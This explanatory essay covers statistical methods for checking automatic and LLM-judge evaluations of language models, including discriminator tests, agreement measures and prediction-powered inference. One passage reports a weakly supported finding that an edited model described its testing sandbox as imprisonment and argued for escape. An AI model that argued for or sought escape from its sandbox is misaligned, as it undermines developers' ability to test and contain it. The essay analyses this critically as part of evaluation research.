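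Perhaps the divergent sentences were longer or more eventful, so that nearly any description fitted them better. Without the low-ranked hypotheses for comparison, this problem would have been hidden, and 64 per cent would have looked like good evidence for the wording of the top ten. One participant completed 500 of the 1,400 trials, which also weakens the statistical evidence.

### Testing a description of two models

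A more recent method relies on telling sources apart. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model with a modified version of itself to find changes that the developers did not intend. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups on similar subjects, and have both models answer the same prompts.
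2. Hold back some prompts from each group, along with all the answers to them.
3. Show GPT-5 about 20 of the remaining answers from each model and ask it to describe the difference in at most 100 words.
4. Give another model, the discriminator, this description and one held-back prompt with one answer. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, the discriminator rates from 0 to 100 how well it matches the description of Model 1. Repeat this 80 to 400 times, with equal numbers of answers from each model.
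5. Test whether Model 1's answers tend to get higher ratings than Model 2's, and correct for the number of hypotheses tested.

The test in the last step is the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the ratings. Suppose three answers from Model 1 get 90, 70 and 40, and three from Model 2 get 60, 30 and 20. There are nine ways to pair an answer from Model 1 with one from Model 2, and Model 1's answer has the higher rating in eight of them. This share, 0.89, is called the AUC. A useless description has an expected AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the models perfectly has an AUC of 1.

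When many hypotheses are tested, some pass by chance. If 135 descriptions were all useless, about seven would still pass at the usual 5 per cent level. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of hypotheses. The 40th of 135 p-values, for example, has a limit of 0.0148. The procedure finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. On average, at most about 5 per cent of the accepted hypotheses should then be false discoveries.

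A "false discovery" here is a description that doesn't help the discriminator separate the models. The correction does not protect against a description that separates them well but is partly untrue.

The whole automatic process costs about 9 cents per hypothesis, while the crowd workers' ratings for D5 cost about $71 per finding. This difference helps explain why researchers ask people to check so little.

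### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the method can identify a known change by instructing one of two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a particular kind of person, such as someone interested in music or a believer in Hinduism. They tested each of 36 personas four times, using prompts about the other 35.

In one example, a prompt asked about same-sex attraction. The unmodified model answered as a neutral AI system, while the copy with a planted persona cited Hindu scriptures. GPT-5's description of the two models mentioned a Hindu perspective, and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly accepted this as a match for the persona.

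Nearly every group of prompts produced a hypothesis that passed the statistical test, with an average AUC of 0.94. At least one hypothesis matched the persona in every run, but one match in 35 is easy to get. The share of prompt groups that produced a match is more informative. It was 65 per cent overall, ranging from 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to, to 88 per cent for a desire to influence the world.

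The hypotheses that did not match still had an average AUC of 0.90. Pope and colleagues report that these hypotheses typically described related but less specific traits. So about a third of the hypotheses separated the models well without naming what the researchers had changed.

All of these match rates depend on the LLM judge, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand. They randomly selected 30 hypotheses that the judge had accepted as matches and 30 that it had rejected. Two of the paper's authors independently decided whether each one matched the planted persona.

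| Comparison | Same answer, out of 60 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two human raters | 46 | 0.55 |
| First rater and LLM judge | 50 | 0.67 |
| Second rater and LLM judge | 46 | 0.53 |

All three gave the same answer for 41 of the 60 hypotheses. Pope and colleagues conclude that the judge disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with each other. That is true of this sample, but the sample is small, so the margin of error is wide. The 95 per cent interval for the human raters' kappa is roughly 0.34 to 0.76.

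This kind of comparison is more convincing when researchers decide beforehand what counts as close enough. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), researchers wanted language models to label 17,930 turns of conversation. Before looking at any scores, they required a model's agreement with human labels to be within 0.05 of the agreement between two human coders. Pope and colleagues' judge would have met that standard with both raters, but a margin of 0.05 means little when the estimates are uncertain by about 0.2.

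The agreement figures also don't show whether the judge accepted too many matches or too few. The first rater disagreed with the judge on ten hypotheses. If the judge had accepted all ten and the rater had rejected them, the match rate by the rater's standard would be about 43 per cent instead of 65. If the judge had rejected all ten, it would be about 77 per cent. A table of the disagreements in each direction would show which error was more common.

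### Real changes, without human ratings

Pope and colleagues also applied the method to three real modifications. One model had learned to reason step by step from another model's answers, the second had ten facts edited in its weights, and the third had been trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed for the reasoning model, about 41 for the edited model and none for the model trained to forget. The last result is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't always produce hypotheses that pass.

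The human check does not cover these hypotheses. In the persona experiment, the raters only had to compare a description with a persona that the researchers already knew, without reading either model's answers. Nobody knows in advance how a real modification has changed a model, so raters would have to read the answers to find out whether a description is true, which the study did not test.

Some of the descriptions are plausible. The edited model often drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and one of the ten edits had introduced the Albanian capital, Tirana. A simple count of place names could confirm this drift.

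Other hypotheses are more alarming and less certain. One concerned sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test AI systems. In summary, the hypothesis was that the original model treated a sandbox as a technical safety tool, while the edited model described it as imprisonment and more often argued for escape. Its AUC was 0.584, about what a D5 phrase with a validity of 0.17 would achieve. On prompts about other subjects, its AUC was 0.492, no better than chance.

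Even if that small difference is real, it could come entirely from the talk of imprisonment. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours long descriptions that combine several differences, and that a description can pass the test even if some of its clauses are inaccurate. To check this description, raters could read answers from both models in random order and mark separately whether each answer describes the sandbox as imprisonment and whether it argues for escape.

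The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the discriminator. In a comparison of three, an average of 29 hypotheses about the edited model passed with Qwen3-Next, the one used in the main experiments, but only 17 passed with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen may be better at detecting small differences, and human ratings of the hypotheses that only Qwen passed would help to show whether it is.

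### Other tools and what people checked

The personas came from a dataset that Ethan Perez and colleagues created for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). It has 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits, and a model's score depends on how readily it agrees with them. Here a language model writes the test instead of the finding, so raters need to check whether each statement expresses its trait. A test that passes this check can still miss relevant changes. On the narcissism statements, the reasoning model's agreement rose by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet Pope and colleagues' description of its written answers had an AUC of 0.90. The reasoning model analysed the statements step by step, while the original model bluntly endorsed or rejected them.

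Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) tested whether their tool, VibeCheck, finds the same differences between human and ChatGPT answers as people do. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had compared the two kinds of answer, which led to a list of ten differences. VibeCheck found eight of them, though some of the matches are loose. For example, the researchers paired "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the human finding that ChatGPT refuses questions outside its knowledge. VibeCheck missed the finding that ChatGPT may invent facts, which a model could easily overlook if it only compares the style and content of two answers.

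This check measures how much the tool misses, but doesn't test whether each of its sentences is true. Dunlap and colleagues also used real users' votes to test whether the differences matter to readers. When they compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the tool's descriptions correctly predicted which model wrote an answer in about 80 per cent of cases, but which answer users preferred in only about 60 per cent. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on either task.

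Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates conversations to test for a particular behaviour, scores them with an LLM judge and writes a report. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so a researcher interested in one behaviour would still need to label more examples. The developers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the best models. Their labels test only the scores, so the report could still be misleading even if the scores were accurate.

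Anthropic uses LLM judges in Petri, a related tool for exploring how a model behaves, to select the most concerning conversations for people to review. Reviewers can catch false alarms this way, but to find problems the judges missed, they would also need to read some conversations the judges rated harmless.

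## From agreement to a confirmed effect

Researchers often defend findings from an automatic scorer by arguing that human raters agree with each other, so their labels are reliable, and that the scorer agrees with the raters, so it can stand in for them. They conclude that the difference the scorer found between two conditions is real.

Agreement among raters does not confirm that two groups of items differ. Raters who agree can share a mistake, and even if their labels are perfect, agreement is measured across all the items together, so it does not show whether the groups differ.

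### A 20-point effect that doesn't exist

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries under prompt A and 100 under prompt B. Raters correctly accept 50 in each group. The scorer gives the same answers, except that it wrongly rejects 20 of prompt B's good summaries.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Accepted by raters | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Accepted by the scorer | 50 | 30 | 80 |
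| Same answer from both | 100 | 80 | 180 |

The scorer's results show prompt B lowering the acceptance rate from 50 to 30 per cent, but prompt B actually has no effect on the rate. Agreement is still 90 per cent and Cohen's kappa is 0.80, and most researchers would be happy with either figure.

A significance test on the scorer's results gives a p-value of about 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the test does not rule out scorer errors, which produced this gap.

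In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations and found that tests on raw scores from LLM judges too often detected effects that did not exist. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk of these false positives was highest when people and the judge agreed almost perfectly. A likely reason is that even a small bias against one condition becomes statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random error, whereas more random error can hide the same bias.

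### Comparing the scorer's errors by condition

In each condition, the scorer's acceptance rate equals the raters' rate plus a net error, which is the share of outputs it wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

scorer's gap = raters' gap + (net error under A − net error under B)

In the example, the gap between prompts A and B is 0 in the raters' labels but 20 points in the scorer's, because the scorer's net error is 0 under A and −20 points under B. If the net error were −20 points under both prompts, the scorer's gap would also be 0. A researcher should therefore report the scorer's errors separately for each condition and recompute the effect from the human labels.

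By the same equation, if each condition has the same number of outputs, the largest possible false gap is twice the overall rate of disagreement. Agreement of 90 per cent allows a false gap of up to 20 points, and 95 per cent allows up to 10. A researcher would need 97.5 per cent agreement to rule out a false gap of more than 5 points from the agreement figure alone.

Human labels for all 200 summaries would give clearer evidence of the scorer's bias than of the effect itself. After allowing for variation in the summaries the model could have written, the difference in the scorer's net error is 20 points, give or take 8. The gap in the raters' labels is 0, give or take 14, so a real difference of 10 points would still be possible.

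In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) compared a scorer's errors between conditions in an experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. Pairs of employees wrote a plan with an AI assistant, either in their own way or by following a fixed procedure. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans out of 22. Plans written with the procedure averaged 10.7 points, compared with 15.6 for the others. Each employee then also wrote a document alone, after one of two kinds of training.

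Eight people graded 96 of the documents, half from each task, without knowing the condition or the model's grades. GPT-4o-mini's grades were 4.9 points higher than theirs, a gap about as large as the effect on the plans. But this gap did not differ significantly between conditions on either task (p = 0.18 and 0.12), and the effect was in the same direction under human grading.

This is the right comparison, although 48 documents per task are too few to show that the errors were equal. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 4 points and each condition supplied half of the documents, the difference in average error between them would be uncertain by about 2.3 points either way. That is tolerable for a 5-point effect on the plans, but not for the 0.8-point difference on the individual task.

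The model's grading errors may also differ between conditions, because it gave longer plans higher grades and the pairs without a procedure wrote 740 words on average, against 454 for the pairs with one. Adjusting for length reduced the effect by a third, to 3.3 points, though this may remove part of a real effect, since a longer plan can contain more good ideas. Human grading also can't correct for the schedule, which put one condition in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

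### Single items and group averages

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three LLM judges rated 2,500 replies from 25 models on five qualities, including wordiness and caution. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Contreras measured agreement both on single items and on group averages, where random errors partly cancel.

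The correlation between human and LLM ratings of single replies ranged from 0.14 (deference to the user) to 0.60 (caution). After the ratings were averaged by model, these two correlations rose to 0.38 and 0.78. An LLM judge that rates single replies poorly may therefore still rank 25 models in roughly the right order.

These figures are probably better than they would be for typical replies, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores. When the judges' averages included all 2,500 replies, their correlations with the human averages were between 0.25 and 0.63. These correlations are also imprecise because there were only 25 models, and the 95 per cent interval for the highest runs from 0.18 to 0.84.

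Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. Across models, the judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the replies, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges were mostly measuring length, and rating more replies would not have changed that.

Contreras also tested whether models behave as they describe themselves in a questionnaire. For responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, although the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59 with each other. A researcher who used only the judges, and cited the 0.59 to justify them, would have concluded that the questionnaire predicts this behaviour.

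The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.042) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five qualities, so it does not establish that the judges were biased. But a gap like this is mathematically unremarkable. If the questionnaire correlates at 0.53 with the judges, and the judges correlate at 0.59 with people, the correlation between the questionnaire and people can be anything from −0.37 to almost 1.

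### Agreement on clear and disputed items

An overall agreement figure also combines items that everyone judges alike with items that divide people. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of item in three sets of human ratings from software engineering. One set covers commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing changes to their code. Six people and GPT-4 rated how well each of 400 messages explained the reason for the change. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

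| How far apart the six ratings were | Messages | Raters with each other | GPT-4 with the raters' median | One rater with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 400 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Identical | 85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| One point | 115 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 200 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

On the disputed half of the messages, GPT-4 scored 0.63 when compared with the median of the human ratings. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, people scored 0.57, which was not significantly different. People scored only 0.40 when compared with one another, but comparing that figure with GPT-4's is unfair because another person's ratings are a less reliable standard than a median.

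In another set, made up of computer code summaries, GPT-4-turbo kept a lead of 0.43 on disputed items even after this adjustment. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed about it. The human had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. The lead arises because the disputed group contains only summaries on which those two raters disagree, and almost anyone else will look better than them on such a group.

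Across all items in each of the three sets, the judges from the original studies agreed with the raters less than a held-out person did, although the difference was not significant for code readability ratings. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

Disputed items can create a false effect if one condition produces more of them, although He and colleagues did not compare conditions. For example, a scorer might wrongly reject 2 per cent of clear summaries and 30 per cent of disputed ones. If 10 per cent of prompt A's summaries and 40 per cent of prompt B's are disputed, it wrongly rejects 4.8 per cent of summaries under A and 13.2 per cent under B, a false gap of 8.4 percentage points. This happens even though the scorer treats each kind of summary the same way under both prompts.

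### Is five out of six good evidence?

Recomputing an effect from human labels often gives only a few comparisons. In the survey by Patel and colleagues, the human and automatic scores moved in the same direction in five of six comparisons. If a coin toss decided whether the directions agreed in each comparison, the probability of at least five matches would be 7/64, or about 0.11. The probability of six matches would be 1/64, or about 0.016.

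The six comparisons were also not independent, because each model's two comparisons were both against C-0-shot. If that prompt's human score happened to be unusually good, both of the other prompts would look worse.

We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that each model's three human scores were equally likely to fall in any order. For Llama 2 13B Chat and Tulu V2 DPO 7B, C-0-shot had the best automatic score, so the chance that both comparisons match is one in three, and the chance that exactly one does is also one in three. For Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, C-0-shot was in the middle, and those chances are one in six and two in three. If the models' results are independent, the probability of at least five matches is 7/54, or about 0.13. It could be higher, because the comparisons for different models used the same respondents and articles.

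Even a small probability would only be evidence against pure chance. Matches could also arise if ratings drifted as respondents went through the headlines in a fixed order. Counting only the direction of changes ignores their size, so a barely visible change in the human scores is treated the same as a large one.

### How many judgements a preference test needs

Researchers can ask directly which of two texts people prefer, but small preferences take many judgements to detect. The chance that a study detects an effect of a given size is its power, and a common target is 80 per cent. If a share *p* of judgements favours prompt A in the long run, the number needed for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level is approximately

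((0.98 + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5))²

The 0.98 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the target power.

| True split of preferences | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 47 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 |
| 55 to 45 | about 780 |

Halving the margin from 10 points above an even split to 5 roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. If the researcher drops ties from the test and 30 per cent of raters see no difference, the researcher needs about 280 judgements to get 194 clear preferences. With one judgement on each of 40 articles, a researcher has less than a one in four chance of detecting a true 60 to 40 preference.

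These numbers assume that every judgement comes from a different person and concerns a different article. Suppose 20 people make 10 judgements each. Because each rater's taste recurs, as in Steen and Markert's simulations, the 200 judgements contain less information than 200 from separate people. To estimate how much less, researchers divide by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here, *m* is the number of judgements per rater and *r* is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. If *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 200 judgements count as about 105 independent ones.

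Each extra judgement from the same rater adds less information. However many judgements the raters make, the total is equivalent to at most the number of raters divided by *r* in independent judgements. With an *r* of 0.1, that limit is 200 for 20 raters and 30 for three. If the aim is to learn about readers in general, three raters therefore cannot supply the 194 independent judgements needed to detect a 60 to 40 preference.

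The loss is small when each person or group contributes few observations. In the individual task of the experiment at Gap, people from the same pair had somewhat similar scores (*r* = 0.14). But the 210 documents came from 155 pairs, so they still counted as about 200 independent documents.

The same reasoning applies to repeated judgements of one document. Studies usually have each rater judge several documents and several raters judge each document, and researchers have two main ways to account for this repetition.

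A mixed model splits each score into an overall average, the effect of the prompt, the rater's strictness, the difficulty of the document, and whatever is left over. It treats the raters and documents as samples from larger populations and widens the margin of error for the prompt's effect accordingly. Even if every rater sees both prompts, some may prefer prompt A more strongly than others do, and some documents may suit one prompt better. The model needs a separate term for each of these variations, or its margin of error will be too small.

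The other method, the bootstrap, resamples whole raters:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the judgements of each rater drawn, and recompute the effect.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

To account for variation between documents as well, the researcher also resamples the documents and multiplies the number of times each judgement's rater was drawn by the number of times its document was drawn. If a rater is drawn twice and a document three times, that rater's judgement of that document counts six times. Neither method works well with three raters, because three people provide little information about how much readers vary. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals in evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

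The choice of statistical method can change a borderline result. Contreras used 906 individual human ratings to test whether language models that describe themselves as wordy also seem wordy to people. A regression that accounted for repeated ratings of the same language model in its margins of error gave p = 0.011. A mixed-effects regression with terms for the language model, the reply and the rater gave p = 0.10, and the interval from resampling whole language models included zero.

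### Correcting many automatic scores with a few human labels

People may have time to label a few hundred texts when a scorer can process thousands. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the small human-labelled sample to estimate the scorer's error and then corrects the large automatic sample. For each condition,

corrected rate = scorer's rate on the large sample + average of (human label − scorer's label) on the small sample

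with labels of 1 for an accepted text and 0 for a rejected one.

Suppose the scorer from the earlier example rates another 2,000 summaries from each prompt and accepts 50 per cent under A and 30 per cent under B. On the 100 human-labelled summaries from each prompt, the average correction is 0 for A and 20 percentage points for B. Both corrected rates are 50 per cent, so the false effect disappears.

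The researcher has to calculate the correction separately for each condition. If the researcher pooled all 200 human labels, both prompts would get the same average correction of 10 points. The corrected rates would be 60 and 40 per cent, and the false gap of 20 points would remain.

The large sample also improves precision. In this example, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 14 for the human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the scorer would take about 270 human labels per prompt instead of 100. The 8-point margin is slightly optimistic because it assumes the scorer never makes errors under A, based only on finding none in A's small sample.

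*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version with a weight, λ:

λ × scorer's rate on the large sample + average of (human label − λ × scorer's label) on the small sample

A weight of 0 ignores the scorer, and a weight of 1 gives the basic formula. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even if the scorer is biased. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

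This method saves more labour when the scorer predicts human labels better within a condition. With the best weight and a very large automatic sample, the share of human labels saved equals the square of the correlation between the scorer's labels and the human labels within a condition. Arawjo suggests using the method only if that square is at least 0.4, and considers a scorer below 0.2 too poor to use.

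Preferences between chatbots may not meet that standard. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's votes in 68 per cent of about 55,000 comparisons from LMArena. If each side wins about half the time, this implies a squared correlation of about 0.13, so GPT-5.2 could replace at most 13 per cent of the votes. The paper trains a second model to predict which of GPT-5.2's choices will match people's, which could help if it identifies the reliable ones.

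The method makes three main assumptions. First, the human-labelled texts must be a random sample of the texts being scored. If people label only the texts that seem hardest, the scorer will appear worse than it is, and the correction will be too large unless the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and adjusts for it. Second, the texts must be independent of each other. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the basic formula is unbiased for samples of any size when the small and large samples are independent and the scorer has the same error rates in both. Third, the human labels must measure what the claim is about, because the method moves the scorer's results towards them.

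The sampling assumption can fail on websites that use past votes to choose which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most earlier work does not cover this case and develops a version that does.

Very small samples are a problem too, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. Arawjo's software stabilises the weight and gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels.

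### How often automatic labels lead to false conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in automatic labels change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. For these tasks, they wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. Some compared, for example, Conservative and Labour manifestos, while others compared texts with and without a certain keyword.

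The researchers tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, using several prompts per task. When the conclusions differed, they counted the one based on the model's labels as wrong. The table shows the results for the best and worst models overall.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found an effect where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed an effect that human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
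| Found an effect in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels, however many there are of each. Both models are now old, but their false positives are informative because a valid test should produce them only about 5 per cent of the time. A likely cause is that the models' errors differ between the groups being compared. For example, a model may treat the word "economy" as a sign of a particular political position, which would distort a comparison between texts with and without that word.

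High accuracy did not prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt reached an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 93 per cent but had a 50 per cent risk of producing a wrong conclusion. Agreement among the human raters did not predict this risk either. This is direct evidence against the argument at the start of the section, but it is weakened because the researchers removed texts on which raters disagreed. Agreement was therefore perfect in many tasks and varied too little overall to test well whether it predicts risk.

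Baumann and colleagues use "hacking" to mean choosing the model or prompt that gives the wanted answer, though a researcher can also do this by accident. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 70 per cent. They therefore recommend choosing the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tested.

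Some of the wrong conclusions reflect only a small difference between the two results. If human labels give p = 0.06 and automatic labels give p = 0.04, the study counts a false positive. Errors were most common near the significance threshold but remained frequent far from it, so these borderline cases don't explain most of the errors.

The study also tested ways to reduce false positives. Using 100 human labels and no automatic ones lowered the false positive rate to about 10 per cent. Mixing human and automatic labels without a correction left it at 30 per cent or more. Two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference lowered the rate, one of them to the intended 5 per cent, but they missed many more real effects than the uncorrected mixture did.

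With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects. This is surprising because a well-tuned correction should do at least as well. Perhaps the methods could not estimate the right weight reliably, or the automatic labels were too poor to add much. A researcher who can collect 1,000 human labels may do better by testing the effect on those alone.

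### If the human labels are in doubt

All these remedies treat human labels as the truth. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that this is no longer justified for recent models. The three authors labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 language models followed the same written rules. In the seven studies where the authors agreed best, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. For every model except the oldest, agreement with the authors was between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also disagreed with people most on texts where people disagreed with each other.

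This is good evidence that a model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one person's label. It does not show that a model can replace people when testing an effect, because the study compares overall agreement and does not check whether the models' errors are spread evenly across the groups a researcher wants to compare. The authors also had no training or practice on the tasks, and acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more.

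For texts with more than one defensible label, Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a range by counting every ambiguous text as a "no" for the lower limit and as a "yes" for the upper limit. Suppose that under prompt A 45 of 100 summaries are clearly acceptable and 10 are ambiguous, while under prompt B 40 are clearly acceptable and 20 are ambiguous. The acceptance rate is between 45 and 55 per cent for A and between 40 and 60 per cent for B, so either prompt could be better by up to 15 percentage points.

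Better instructions can narrow that range. In one of the 14 studies, the researchers rewrote the labelling rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64 when they relabelled the same texts.
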